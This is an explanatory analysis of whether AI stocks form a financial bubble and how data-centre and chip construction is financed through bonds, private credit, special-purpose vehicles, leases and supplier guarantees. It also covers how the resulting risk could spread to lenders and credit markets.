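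The point about deficits is weaker than the point about customers who pay with their suppliers' money. Deficits support the profits of supermarkets and banks as well as AI companies, so they are not evidence that AI stocks in particular are too expensive. They also tend to grow in a recession, when tax revenue falls, so this support would probably not disappear in a crash.

#### The study behind the 97% estimate

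Economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge estimated the probability of an AI bubble from the way journalists write about markets. They used large language models to analyse about 796,000 articles from *The Economist*, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. The models identified about 468,000 that discussed financial markets at length and scored each for signs of a bubble, such as excited language about quick profits.

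The articles ran from 1843 to 2013, according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026). The economists studied 22 bubbles in ten countries, including the British railway mania of the 1840s and the housing boom before 2008. They turned the scores into an index and estimated the probability of a bubble with three statistical models that each weighted the scores differently.

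The estimated probability of an AI financial bubble in September 2026 was 97% in one model and about 40% in the other two. The 97% estimate came from a dynamic factor model, which assumes that one hidden quantity makes many measurements rise and fall together, and estimates that quantity from their shared movement. The same model's estimate for the dot-com peak was 92%, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), an article by a Russian state news agency.

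Headlines mostly used the 97% estimate. The average of the three estimates is 59%, but there is no evidence that the models deserve equal weight, and the result depends heavily on which model is used. Even the lowest estimate, 40%, is far above the historical average, so all three are cause for concern.

The economists also tested how well the index distinguished bubbles from normal times. When they compared a random bubble month with a random normal month, the index was higher in the bubble month 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the dot-com bubble, the figure was 94%. Wilkins gives 94% as the probability of a bubble before the dot-com crash, probably by confusing it with this test result.

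Financial journalists warn of crashes far too often. 中财网's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026) reports that their articles implied an average 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed 5.7% of the time. Marco Grotteria and his fellow economists therefore looked for warnings that were unusually strong by journalists' own standards. Grotteria said journalists were now warning more strongly than usual.

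The study is useful evidence that AI stocks were overpriced in September, but it does not justify 97% confidence. Its archive ends in 2013, and its method may work less well on later articles. A language model trained on modern text also contains information about what happened after the dot-com boom. Unless the economists corrected for this, the index may perform better on past bubbles than it would on a new one.

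### Whether a large fall is likely

None of the study's figures measures the chance of an imminent crash or an economic downturn, as The Intellectualist (2026) points out in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*. Techkoll reports that the study's economists distinguish between finding a bubble and predicting when it will burst. London Business School was less careful when it promoted the research on 25 November. Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, advised business leaders to prepare for a crash.

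High readings of the index have tended to come before poor returns on the Nasdaq over the following 12 to 24 months, according to Techkoll. 中财网 reports that using the index reduced the error in forecasts of the next 12 months' return by 11%. At that rate, forecasts that typically missed by 20 percentage points would miss by about 18. The improvement is real, but far too small for a saver to rely on when deciding when to sell.

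Other measures of overvaluation have the same problem. A common one is the CAPE ratio, which divides share prices by average profits over the previous ten years, adjusted for inflation. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* found that a high ratio was usually followed by poor returns over the next ten years, but had no relationship with returns over the next year.

In December 1996, when the S&P 500 was at 744, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan asked whether "irrational exuberance" had made shares too expensive. The index roughly doubled by March 2000, and even at the bottom of the dot-com crash in October 2002 it was at 777. Greenspan had good reason to worry, but someone who sold because of his speech could not have bought the index back for much less at any point in the next six years.

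Professional forecasters also disagree about the risk. CEIBS's *AI Bubble* notes that the Bank of England and Goldman Sachs published reports with different conclusions on the same day in October 2025. According to Evidence Investor, Robin Greenwood of Harvard Business School and Christian Stolborg of Copenhagen Business School studied 5,306 booms and busts over 43 years and found that bubbles do not become obvious before they burst.

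The BIS relies on a longer history. It compares AI with the canal boom of the 1830s, the railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom. In all four, a useful technology attracted more investment than it could repay, and the boom ended in recession. But four cases are a small sample, and booms that faded slowly are less likely to be on the list, because people remember booms partly for ending badly.

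In the past, central banks often ended bubbles by raising interest rates. Sharma argues that governments now owe so much that bond investors could do the same by demanding higher interest on long-term loans. Suppose a data-centre company owes $10 billion at 6%, so its interest is $600 million a year, and it has $700 million a year to pay it. If it has to replace the loan with one at 8%, its interest rises to $800 million and it can no longer pay. Lenders would foresee this and refuse to finance its next project.

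The November sell-off only partly fits this mechanism. Higher rates may explain the trouble at CoreWeave and Nebius, which borrow to build, better than they explain the fall of the whole market, since bond yields fell on 5 November.

The S&P 500 had fallen 11.6% by 20 November, much less than in any of the three earlier crashes. People fear a lasting fall several times larger.

### Whether borrowed money stands behind AI assets

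*Leveraged Bubbles* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2015) examined house and share prices in 17 countries over 140 years. It counted a bubble when prices rose well above their trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. Bubbles that came with a boom in lending made a financial crisis more likely, and deeper recessions and slower recoveries tended to follow them. Housing bubbles financed by credit were especially dangerous.

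*Will the AI Bubble Trigger a Financial Crisis?*, by the law professor Allen (2025), draws on similar research. Many stock market bubbles have burst since the Second World War without a financial crisis. But a stock bubble fed by borrowed money can cause one, and Allen gives the 1920s boom before the Great Depression as an example.

It is unclear which group AI belongs to. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor measured bank lending to the whole private sector. Much of the borrowing for AI is through bonds and private credit (loans from investment funds and other non-bank lenders), which bank statistics only partly capture. US households also owe less relative to their incomes than in 2008, so AI borrowing could rise quickly without a general credit boom.

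*The AI Boom May Be Sowing Seeds of Another Financial Crisis* appeared in Advisor Perspectives on 6 November 2026 but was complete by 4 November, the day before the Nasdaq plunged. It puts the cost of the AI build-out at more than $10 trillion if companies carry out all their current plans. The money comes from companies' profits and new shares, but also from bonds, private loans, leases that do not appear as debt in company accounts, and guarantees from hyperscalers and Nvidia.

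The danger depends largely on how that total is divided among these sources. If a hyperscaler pays for a useless data centre from its own profits, its shareholders lose money but no lender does. If it guarantees a developer's loan, it may have to repay that loan just when its own business is weak.

In *The AI trade is too big not to fail*, published by Engelsberg Ideas on 14 September 2026, the investment strategist David Roche estimates that hyperscalers and AI developers have $356 billion of long-term debt and $248 billion of lease liabilities. Their off-balance-sheet commitments are about four times as large, with about $900 billion for further leases and $1.5 trillion for purchases of chips and data centres.

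But a promise to buy chips is different from a loan. If a company cancels an order, the supplier loses a sale, but a lender loses money only if the supplier then cannot pay its debts. Roche's figures show how many businesses depend on the boom, but they overstate how much money lenders have at risk.

The best reply to the fear of debt comes from the BIS's own economists. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged that the risks to the economy and to financial stability "appear moderate". They expected companies to shift from using their own cash to borrowing, with private credit playing a rapidly growing role. They also noted that share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets. Shareholders were thus much more optimistic than lenders, and cautious lenders usually demand better terms.

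This judgement predates the BIS annual report and much of 2026's borrowing, so it may no longer hold. The Levy Institute's *Minsky's Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash* is far more pessimistic and suggests the next crash may be bigger than that of 2008. It applies the ideas of the economist Hyman Minsky, who argued that long periods of stability encourage people to take on debts they can repay only if they can keep borrowing. His theory does not set a level of debt at which a crisis begins, so it cannot show whether AI borrowers have reached that level.

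### Whether lenders could absorb the losses

Some lenders can afford to lose much more than others. Suppose a private credit fund lends out $200 million, half of it from investors and half borrowed from a bank. Direct lending funds, which lend to companies without a bank in between, now have about 15% of their loans in AI and information technology, according to the BIS. At that share, this fund would have $30 million in those loans. If a third of them went unpaid and the fund recovered half of what those borrowers owed, it would lose $5 million. Its investors would lose 5% of their money and the bank would lose nothing.

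Even if all $30 million vanished, the investors would still bear the whole loss. Lehman had $3 of its own money for every $100 of assets, and could not have survived a loss even a quarter as large relative to its assets. The comparison favours those who expect no crisis, but it relies on an average. Some funds have lent far more to AI, and a recession would cause other loans to fail too.

Banks were also in better condition than in 2008. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve described the banking system as "sound and resilient", according to Bloomberg's *Fed Says Vulnerabilities Tied to Financial Leverage 'Notable'* (2025). The Fed was more worried about hedge funds and life insurers. Hedge funds' leverage was at its highest since regulators began tracking it in its current form more than a decade earlier.

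The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in May, again found that valuation pressures were elevated. High asset prices are only one of four weaknesses that the Federal Reserve assesses separately, along with borrowing by businesses and households, leverage at financial companies, and the risk that those companies lose their funding. The report uses data up to 23 April, so it does not cover how lenders coped with the November fall.

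Allen explains how hedge funds could turn a fall in AI stocks into losses for banks. Suppose a fund puts in $100 million, borrows $300 million and buys $400 million of shares. Its lender lets it own at most $4 of shares for each dollar of its own money. If prices fall 10%, the shares are worth $360 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $60 million. It may now own only $240 million of shares, so it must sell $120 million, a third of what it holds. If these sales push prices down another 5%, the fund loses a further $12 million and must sell another $36 million.

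Economists call this a fire sale. It can spread to unrelated markets, because a fund that needs cash sells whatever it can, and it can leave the bank with a loss if prices fall faster than the fund can sell. Allen cites an estimate that hedge funds were borrowing a record $6.2 trillion in early 2025, and that banks had lent $1.7 trillion to non-bank financial companies, or 13% of their loans.

These totals cover much more than AI. Hedge funds, for example, borrow heavily to trade government bonds. The $6.2 trillion therefore shows that a fire sale could spread widely if it began, but not that a fall in AI stocks would start one.

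Schmedders, writing on 3 December, after the November fall, worried that apparently separate investments depend on the same few customers. When the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for two separate companies that had borrowed to build data centres for Meta. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. An investor who owned bonds from several AI projects might be much less diversified than they seemed.

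Suppose a lender makes ten equal loans, each with a 10% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that at least five fail is about 1 in 600. If all ten borrowers depend on one customer and fail together when it stops buying, the chance is 1 in 10. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the lender is far more likely to lose everything when the borrowers share a customer.

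Schmedders accepts that lenders benefit from having Meta or Microsoft as the customer, since few companies are as able to pay. But he argues that the damage could spread even if neither company defaults, because a cut in either one's future spending could lower the value of many investments at once and make lenders unwilling to finance new projects. He notes that the European Central Bank gave a similar warning in November.

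Some investors had already reduced their exposure. The bond manager Pimco had sold about half of its investments in two large data-centre projects by late October, before bond prices fell. The sales protected Pimco's clients but passed the risk to the buyers.

### Whether other borrowers would lose access to credit

A collapse in lending to AI companies would become a financial crisis only if sound businesses in other industries also had trouble borrowing. The BIS describes one way this could happen, starting with a fall in share prices. Suppose a company has assets worth $10 billion and debts of $6 billion, leaving a buffer of $4 billion. If investors decide that the assets are worth only $7 billion, the buffer shrinks to $1 billion. The company has not missed a payment, but default is now more likely, so lenders charge more or refuse to lend.

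If prices fell for many companies at once, credit could become scarce across the economy. The BIS warned in June that higher interest rates or an AI bust could cause a "corporate credit freeze". It said that share and corporate bond prices had fallen sharply together in the 2008 crisis and the "dash for cash" of March 2020, and that another such fall could be similarly disruptive.

Some press reports made the comparison more alarming. The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) mentions only the 2008 crisis, which damaged lending for years, and leaves out March 2020. Investors rushed to sell even government bonds that month as the pandemic spread, but the Federal Reserve intervened and companies could borrow again within weeks. The BIS was describing a possibility, not predicting a second 2008, and it said that large falls in both markets together were rare.

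Private credit could spread the shock to companies outside AI. These funds lend mainly to small and medium-sized companies, which create many jobs. According to the BIS, some funds sold to ordinary investors had already received so many withdrawal requests that they sold assets and returned money, even though their contracts did not require it. A fund that needs cash to repay investors makes fewer new loans. The fund in the earlier example could survive its AI losses and still refuse the bakery chain a loan.

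A lender can stop lending without failing, which partly answers the objection that lenders have enough capital. Zhang Tao, the BIS's chief representative for Asia and the Pacific, added that a correction could move much faster than earlier banking crises because financial companies now have so many links with each other. *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (Wu, 2026) reports that he was also worried about how little regulators can see of hedge funds and private credit.

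But if private credit funds stop lending to sound companies, banks with enough capital may lend to them instead, because the loans would be profitable. This did not happen in 2008, because the banks themselves were short of capital. It would also be harder if banks had large losses on their loans to private credit funds. The fear of a full crisis is therefore most convincing if banks and private credit funds get into trouble together.

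### The case for losses without a crisis

Allen acknowledged in October 2025 that most experts expected an AI crash to resemble the dot-com crash more than the 2008 financial crisis. Dario Perkins of TS Lombard reached a similar conclusion in his October 2026 scenario, in which investors lose $20 trillion but few lenders fail. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt Law School thinks the result could resemble either episode, according to The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*.

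Those who expect no crisis argue that shareholders would bear most of the losses and that the largest companies could pay their debts with income from their other businesses. They expect credit losses on weaker borrowers to fall first on investors in bonds and private funds. Many of those investors have borrowed little or cannot withdraw their money quickly, so their losses need not force them to sell. The telecoms bankruptcies after 2000 followed this pattern.

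This argument explains why the damage might stop, and the record since 1945 supports it. Its weak point is that it assumes the people who appear to own the risk really do. In March 2007, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke said that trouble with subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with poor credit histories, would probably be contained. But many banks turned out to have kept or guaranteed investments that they seemed to have passed on to others.

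The same could be true of AI debt. Banks lend to the private credit funds, insurers invest in them, and the BIS calls banks' exposure to them "growing and opaque". It also warns that several lenders may have accepted the same asset as security. If a borrower pledges the same $100 million of chips for two $80 million loans, each lender may think its loan is safe. If the borrower defaults, the chips cannot repay both loans, even at their full value.

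Allen thinks the financial system may well survive an AI crash, especially a slow one, because hedge funds could sell gradually and lenders could build up reserves against bad loans. A sudden fall would be more dangerous even if prices ended up at the same level. If a company's shares decline over five years, some of its investors may be ruined, but its lenders would have many chances to stop lending before the money runs out.

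## How AI construction is financed and where the debts are linked

In the second half of 2026, borrowers owed about $1 trillion for AI data centres and chips. About half of this debt was hyperscalers' ordinary bonds. Much of the rest was owed by smaller companies and by special-purpose vehicles, separate companies set up to own one project and borrow against it. Many of these borrowers depend on payments from a single customer. The largest technology companies had also promised trillions of dollars in future rent and purchases, most of which did not yet count as debt.

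### From cash to borrowing

Until 2024, the largest technology companies paid for most of their investment with cash from their own businesses. That has changed, according to *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* by Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The five big hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) invested about $380 billion in 2025 and were on course to invest about twice that in 2026. At that pace, their investment would soon exceed the cash their businesses bring in.

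Bonds fill part of the gap. The five companies issued about $120 billion of them in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade ratings, which rating agencies give to borrowers they consider unlikely to default. If hyperscalers spent the whole sum on AI, it would cover around 40% of their investment for the year.

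AI construction will probably require much more borrowing. The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost over $5 trillion in five years. The Bank expected about half of the money, which would be at least $2.5 trillion, to come from outside the hyperscalers, mostly as debt.

Hepp stresses that the hyperscalers are not in financial difficulty. A Meta bond is a claim on the whole company, including its advertising profits, so an unprofitable data centre would not stop Meta from repaying it. Lenders to a single data centre have no such claim on Meta unless it has given them a guarantee.

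### How much borrowers already owe

Hepp divides the existing debt into five types.

| Type of debt | Amount outstanding | What normally repays it |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' bonds | about $520 billion | The whole company's income |
| Loans for data centres and other projects | about $250 billion | Rent from the project's tenants |
| Private credit | about $200 billion | Varies by deal |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | about $60 billion | Payments from a group of assets |
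| Specialist cloud companies' loans secured on chips and other assets | about $35 billion | Customers' payments for computing |
| Total | about $1,065 billion | |

Asset-backed securities are tradable bonds repaid from income such as the rent from several data centres. The private credit figure is Hepp's own estimate, because funds disclose little about these loans. The total is therefore rough, and would be too high if some private loans are also counted under projects.

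Project loans usually fall due much sooner than hyperscalers' bonds. A developer may have to refinance several times during a data centre's life, and each time it needs a lender who is still confident in the project.

Loans secured on chips are the smallest group but among the riskiest. As with a mortgage, the lender can take the chips and sell them if the borrower stops paying. But chips lose their value sooner than most houses because faster ones replace them every two or three years. Nobody yet knows how much a large stock of used AI chips would sell for, particularly if several lenders had to sell at once.

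The table leaves out more than $500 billion that private credit funds had lent to software companies by the end of 2025. Much of the alarm about AI and private credit concerned those loans, partly because AI might take customers from software companies. Data-centre lenders have the opposite worry, that demand for AI will be too weak. Adding the two groups of loans together would exaggerate how much lenders could lose in any one scenario.

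### Commitments that are not yet debt

Hyperscalers often sign contracts to use data centres and chips that someone else owns. The owner borrows from banks, bond investors or private credit funds against the promised payments. In *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), six European Central Bank (ECB) economists call such promises "debt-like in economic terms".

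US accounting rules keep a lease off the customer's balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes, until the customer can use the asset. If a hyperscaler signs a ten-year lease in 2026, at $1 billion a year, on a data centre that opens in 2028, it records no debt for the lease until 2028. It then records about $7.4 billion, which is what the ten yearly payments are worth in 2028 at an interest rate of 6%.

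According to Hepp, the rating agency S&P found that hyperscalers had signed about $675 billion of leases that had not yet started. David Roche estimated future leases at about $900 billion, but he also counted those of AI developers. Hyperscalers have also promised to buy chips and electricity, sometimes under take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay even if it does not use what it ordered. Guarantees are harder to count because the company pays only if something goes wrong.

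Adding these commitments to the debts in the table would overstate how much lenders could lose. If a developer borrows $8 billion to build a data centre and a hyperscaler promises $10 billion in rent, the rent repays the loan. The two add up to $18 billion, but the lender can lose at most the $8 billion it lent, plus unpaid interest.

Hepp warns that a ten-year contract gives lenders little protection if the customer can cancel after 90 days.

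### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Meta is building Hyperion, a very large data centre in Louisiana, through a venture in which it owns 20% and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80%. A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet raised about $27 billion in debt for the project. Schmedders, citing Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School, says this was around 90% of the project's value. At that ratio, the project was worth about $30 billion and its owners' stake about $3 billion, so a 10% fall in the project's value would wipe out their stake.

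The structure kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. The bonds were rated A+, well within investment grade, and yielded 6.58%, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At that rate, interest on $27 billion is about $1.8 billion a year.

Meta's rent helps cover the debt payments. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that $1.12 of cash is available for every $1 due. A fall of about 11% in that cash would use up the margin, and a fall of 20% would leave about 10% of the payments uncovered.

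Such a thin margin can be enough while Meta pays its rent. The leases can run until 2049, but Meta can leave at each four-year renewal, and a new tenant might pay much less. If Meta leaves, the data centre goes up for sale, and Meta has promised to cover the shortfall if the price is below an agreed minimum.

Suppose the vehicle still owes $24 billion when Meta leaves, and the agreed minimum is $22 billion.

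| Sale price | Meta adds | Lenders receive | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $26 billion | nothing | $24 billion | nothing |
| $23 billion | nothing | $23 billion | $1 billion |
| $15 billion | $7 billion | $22 billion | $2 billion |
| $15 billion, with no guarantee | nothing | $15 billion | $9 billion |

With the guarantee, lenders rely mostly on Meta's ability to pay rather than on the resale price of a data centre in rural Louisiana. Few companies are better able to pay, and Meta's advertising business does not depend on other companies' demand for computing. The guarantee also makes Meta less likely to leave in a slump. For example, if four more years of rent cost $8 billion and leaving cost $7 billion, Meta would save only $1 billion by leaving.

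But the risk has moved to Meta, whose shareholders and other lenders would bear the cost of a large payment. Meta has a similar arrangement for a data centre in El Paso, Texas, where funds run by BlackRock own 80% and a vehicle called Sopaipilla raised about $12.5 billion in bonds. Nearly $40 billion of debt in two legally separate vehicles therefore depends heavily on Meta.

### The chips leased to Anthropic

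One special-purpose vehicle exists to supply Anthropic with chips. Apollo and Blackstone, both investment firms, set it up in June 2026 to borrow $35 billion. Hepp explains how it works:

1. The vehicle, which Apollo's financing arm owns, borrows the money and buys chips that Broadcom makes.
2. It leases the chips to Anthropic, so Anthropic does not record the $35 billion as its own borrowing.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
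4. If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle can sell the chips.
5. If the sale raises too little to repay the debt, Broadcom has promised to cover the shortfall.

Senior and junior investors in this deal take different risks. Hepp describes the senior notes, which are repaid first, as a claim on Broadcom's promise, and the junior notes as a claim on the chips. Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the vehicle owes $20 billion on senior notes and $5 billion on junior ones, and that Broadcom's promise protects only the senior notes. If the chips sell for $22 billion, senior investors are repaid in full and junior investors get $2 billion. If they sell for $10 billion, senior investors get all of it, Broadcom must pay them the other $10 billion they are owed, and junior investors get nothing.

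Broadcom's promise let the vehicle borrow from senior investors at close to Broadcom's own interest rate. But the promise carries what bankers call wrong-way risk. The chips are most likely to sell cheaply after a collapse in demand for AI computing, which would also reduce Broadcom's sales and make its promise harder to keep, since Broadcom earns much of its money from AI chips.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% chance that Anthropic stops paying and a 2% chance that Broadcom cannot pay. If the two events are unrelated, the chance of both is 0.2%, or 1 in 500. But if the chance that Broadcom cannot pay rises to 20% when Anthropic has stopped paying, the chance of both is 2%, or 1 in 50. That is ten times what investors would estimate if they assumed the events were unrelated.

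Hepp compares Broadcom to the bond insurers that guaranteed many mortgage investments in the years before 2008. When house prices fell across the US, so many claims arrived together that some insurers could not pay. The comparison is useful but too harsh on Broadcom, which also sells networking equipment and business software. Anthropic might fail because its customers moved to a rival, in which case demand for chips could remain high and Broadcom's guarantee would work as intended.

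Anthropic's listing in November also makes an early default less likely. The offering was worth about $81 billion, more than twice the vehicle's debt, although Anthropic has many other bills.

### CoreWeave's customers and loans

CoreWeave has no advertising or software business, so it must repay its lenders from the rent it earns on its chips. Microsoft provided about two-thirds of that revenue in 2025. If Microsoft had halved its purchases and no other customer had made up the difference, CoreWeave would have lost about a third of its revenue and still owed its lenders the same amount.

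Long contracts reduce this danger, but only while they last. According to Schmedders, one of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. For example, a cloud company that borrows $1 billion for five years, repays $200 million a year and has a three-year customer contract still owes $400 million when the contract ends. It must then find someone to rent three-year-old chips, though many customers may prefer newer ones.

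The lender could remove this risk by demanding full repayment within three years. The borrower would then have to repay about $333 million a year instead of $200 million, which its rental income might not cover. A longer loan makes the project affordable, but the lender then relies on demand for old chips.

Nvidia has taken on part of that bet. In September 2025 it agreed to a $6.3 billion deal, running until early 2032, to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. The deal reassures lenders, but it has the same weakness as Broadcom's guarantee. CoreWeave is most likely to have unsold capacity when demand for AI is weak, which is also when Nvidia's chip sales would be falling.

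Some lenders to CoreWeave, a cloud company, manage ordinary people's savings. About two years before the November sell-off, CoreWeave borrowed $7.5 billion from a group that included funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle, and CDPQ, which manages pension money in Canada. In August 2026, a Fidelity mutual fund held CoreWeave bonds with a face value of about $40 million. They made up more than 1.6% of its portfolio, which is too small a share to threaten the fund.

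### Circular financing

Circular financing is a deal in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which then buys the supplier's products. A simple version has three steps:

1. A chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI developer.
2. The developer spends the $10 billion on the chipmaker's chips.
3. The chips cost $3 billion to make, so the chipmaker reports sales of $10 billion and a profit of $7 billion.

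The chipmaker now has $3 billion less cash than it started with, and it owns shares that cost it $10 billion. If the developer finds enough paying customers, those shares may be a very good investment. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses the $10 billion. After counting its $7 billion profit, it is $3 billion worse off, which is what the chips cost to make.

A deal can raise the chipmaker's market value by much more than the deal is worth. If investors value the chipmaker at 25 times its yearly profit and expect similar sales every year, an extra $7 billion of profit adds $175 billion to its market value. They may not realise that the chipmaker financed those sales itself.

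The ECB economists similarly say that when cloud companies and AI developers buy or lease chips with the chipmaker's help, expected revenue looks higher at both the chipmaker and its customer, because part of the demand comes from the companies' own financing decisions. They also mention Nvidia's stakes in CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Lichtenberg reports.

Companies that invest in AI developers can report higher profits without selling their stakes. Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and report a gain as "other income" when the value of those stakes rises. If a company owned 10% of a developer whose value rose from $500 billion to $1 trillion, it could report a $50 billion gain without receiving any cash. If the developer's value then fell back, the company would have to report a loss.

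The International Monetary Fund (IMF) tried to measure circular deals in its October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*. Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns* puts the total at $1.4 trillion in orders from only 14 deals, supported by $650 billion in loans. Even if customers spent all the loans on these orders, they would still need $750 billion from their own revenue, other lenders or new investors.

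The $1.4 trillion is the value of orders, many of which suppliers will deliver over several years, not money that lenders have already paid out. It is more useful as a measure of how much future revenue depends on a small number of deals.

#### Suppliers in other industries

Suppliers financed their customers long before the AI boom. Carmakers lend to drivers, and aircraft makers have helped airlines pay for jets. A supplier often understands its product better than a bank does, and it can resell the product if the customer stops paying. Defenders of the AI deals can argue that Nvidia is doing what many sensible manufacturers do, and that its customers want the chips because people pay to use AI.

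This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the deals are improper or the demand is fake, but it is weaker evidence that the deals are safe. A carmaker lends to millions of people, most of whom earn their wages outside the car industry. If one borrower loses a job, the others keep paying, and the carmaker can sell the repossessed car in a large used-car market. By contrast, the $1.4 trillion of orders reported by the IMF came from 14 deals. Many of the customers need new investment to pay for their purchases, and that investment depends on the same optimism about AI as the supplier's share price.

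The telephone equipment industry of the late 1990s is a closer comparison. Lucent, a large American manufacturer, lent new telephone companies money to buy its equipment. Many of them went bankrupt after 2000, and Lucent lost those customers and much of the money it had lent them. Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent was, so it could survive much larger losses, but its customers may have trouble replacing its financial support.

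The Bank of England was also concerned about how many companies in the AI supply chain rely on Nvidia's backing, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). Some investors have started to speak of a "Bank of Nvidia". Unlike Nvidia, a real bank must hold capital against its loans and guarantees and undergo inspection by regulators.

### How one spending cut can lower several investments

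An investor who owns shares, bonds and a private credit fund can still depend on one customer's plans. Suppose an investor splits $100,000 equally among the four investments below. A hyperscaler then announces that it will build much less next year than planned, but it keeps paying every lease and invoice it has already agreed to.

| Investment | Why its value falls | Assumed fall | Loss on $25,000 |
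|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's shares | The hyperscaler will order fewer chips | 20% | $5,000 |
| Bonds of a data-centre vehicle | The hyperscaler is less likely to renew its lease | 7% | $1,750 |
| Bonds of a specialist cloud company | The company may struggle to replace its loans | 15% | $3,750 |
| Private credit fund | The fund lowers the value of its AI loans | 4% | $1,000 |
| Total | | 11.5% | $11,500 |

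The data-centre bond in this example falls in price because investors now want a higher return for taking the risk, even though nobody has missed a payment. If a ten-year bond pays $6 a year on $100 and investors start to demand 7%, they will pay only about $93 for it. An owner who keeps the bond until it is repaid will still receive all the promised payments, so the $7 drop is a paper loss.

The paper loss can become a credit loss if a borrower needs a new loan. A data centre with only $1.12 for every $1 of interest due could not afford to replace a 6% loan with one at 7%, because each $1 of interest would rise to about $1.17. If lenders refused to refinance, as Schmedders fears, even more borrowers would struggle to repay their loans.

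S&P lowered its outlook on Meta, Beignet and Sopaipilla although none of them had defaulted, a small real example of common exposure.

Spreading money among projects for different customers reduces risk only if those customers are unlikely to get into trouble at the same time. Before Pimco cut its holdings by about half, its funds had put about $18 billion into debt for a Meta data centre and $10 billion into debt for an Oracle one. A fall in demand for AI could have hurt both investments, even though trouble at Meta alone would not have hurt the Oracle debt.

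Hepp gives two examples from July of events that could weaken demand for AI computing and reduce what customers pay for it, whichever cloud company they use. A Chinese laboratory released a free AI model nearly as good as the leading American ones, and US lawmakers proposed letting the government shut down the most powerful models.

One contract can also make the industry look stronger than it is. When a developer agrees to buy computing from a cloud company, the cloud company reports future sales, and its lender treats the same agreement as evidence that the loan is safe. A chipmaker may expect an order because the cloud company will need more chips. All three are relying on the same customer's ability to pay, so their optimism amounts to a single piece of evidence.

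Some customers may struggle. The research firm Gartner projects that, through 2030, AI revenue will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data-centre owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. Any shortfall in debt repayments would be smaller, because part of that gap is profit that owners could forgo and still repay their lenders.

Common exposure is also less dangerous when investors can wait. Slok (2026) argues that pension funds, insurers and government investment funds are better suited to financing a data centre than banks are, because bank depositors can withdraw their money overnight. An insurer that will not need its money for 20 years can hold a bond even if its price falls. Slok is the chief economist of Apollo, which sells such investments, but his argument is sound for lenders with long-term money. Being able to wait helps less when the asset is a chip that may be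 out of date in three years, and it does not help a borrower who needs a new loan.

### What the central banks' $4 trillion figures count

The Bank of England and the ECB both published totals of about $4 trillion in November 2026, but the totals cover different obligations. The Bank of England's includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The ECB's includes only commitments kept off the companies' balance sheets. The Federal Reserve published a third estimate, which covers signed leases that have not started, take-or-pay contracts and guarantees of assets' future value.

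| | Bank of England | ECB | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 26 November | 18 November | 17 November |
| Amount | just over $4 trillion | more than $4 trillion | more than $3 trillion |
| Companies | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia, Broadcom, Anthropic | Seven large technology companies |
| Includes existing debt | Yes | No | No |

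The three totals overlap heavily, so adding them would count many of the same contracts two or three times. The ECB's figure alone may also count some demand more than once. Suppose Anthropic promises to buy $100 billion of computing from Alphabet, and Alphabet orders $60 billion of chips from Broadcom to supply it. Anthropic and Alphabet have then committed $160 billion, but all of it depends on the $100 billion that Anthropic expects to spend.

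These figures are not estimates of losses. A company that promises $10 billion in rent over ten years will receive ten years of computing in return. A $10 billion guarantee might cost nothing, or $2 billion if an asset sells for slightly less than expected. If hyperscalers cancelled a quarter of $4 trillion in commitments, the direct result would be up to $1 trillion in lost sales for their suppliers, not unpaid loans. Hepp estimates that a severe crash would cause credit losses of $60 billion to $140 billion, or 1.5% to 3.5% of $4 trillion.

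The figures are still a concern because they show how much companies have committed on the assumption that demand for AI will keep growing. The ECB said its total was "well in excess of" the debts and other liabilities that the companies already report. If profits are lower than expected, it expects the hidden debt to appear gradually on their balance sheets and their credit ratings to worsen. Leases will appear there when data centres open, even if all goes well. The danger is that companies will add large new debts to their balance sheets just as their profits fall.

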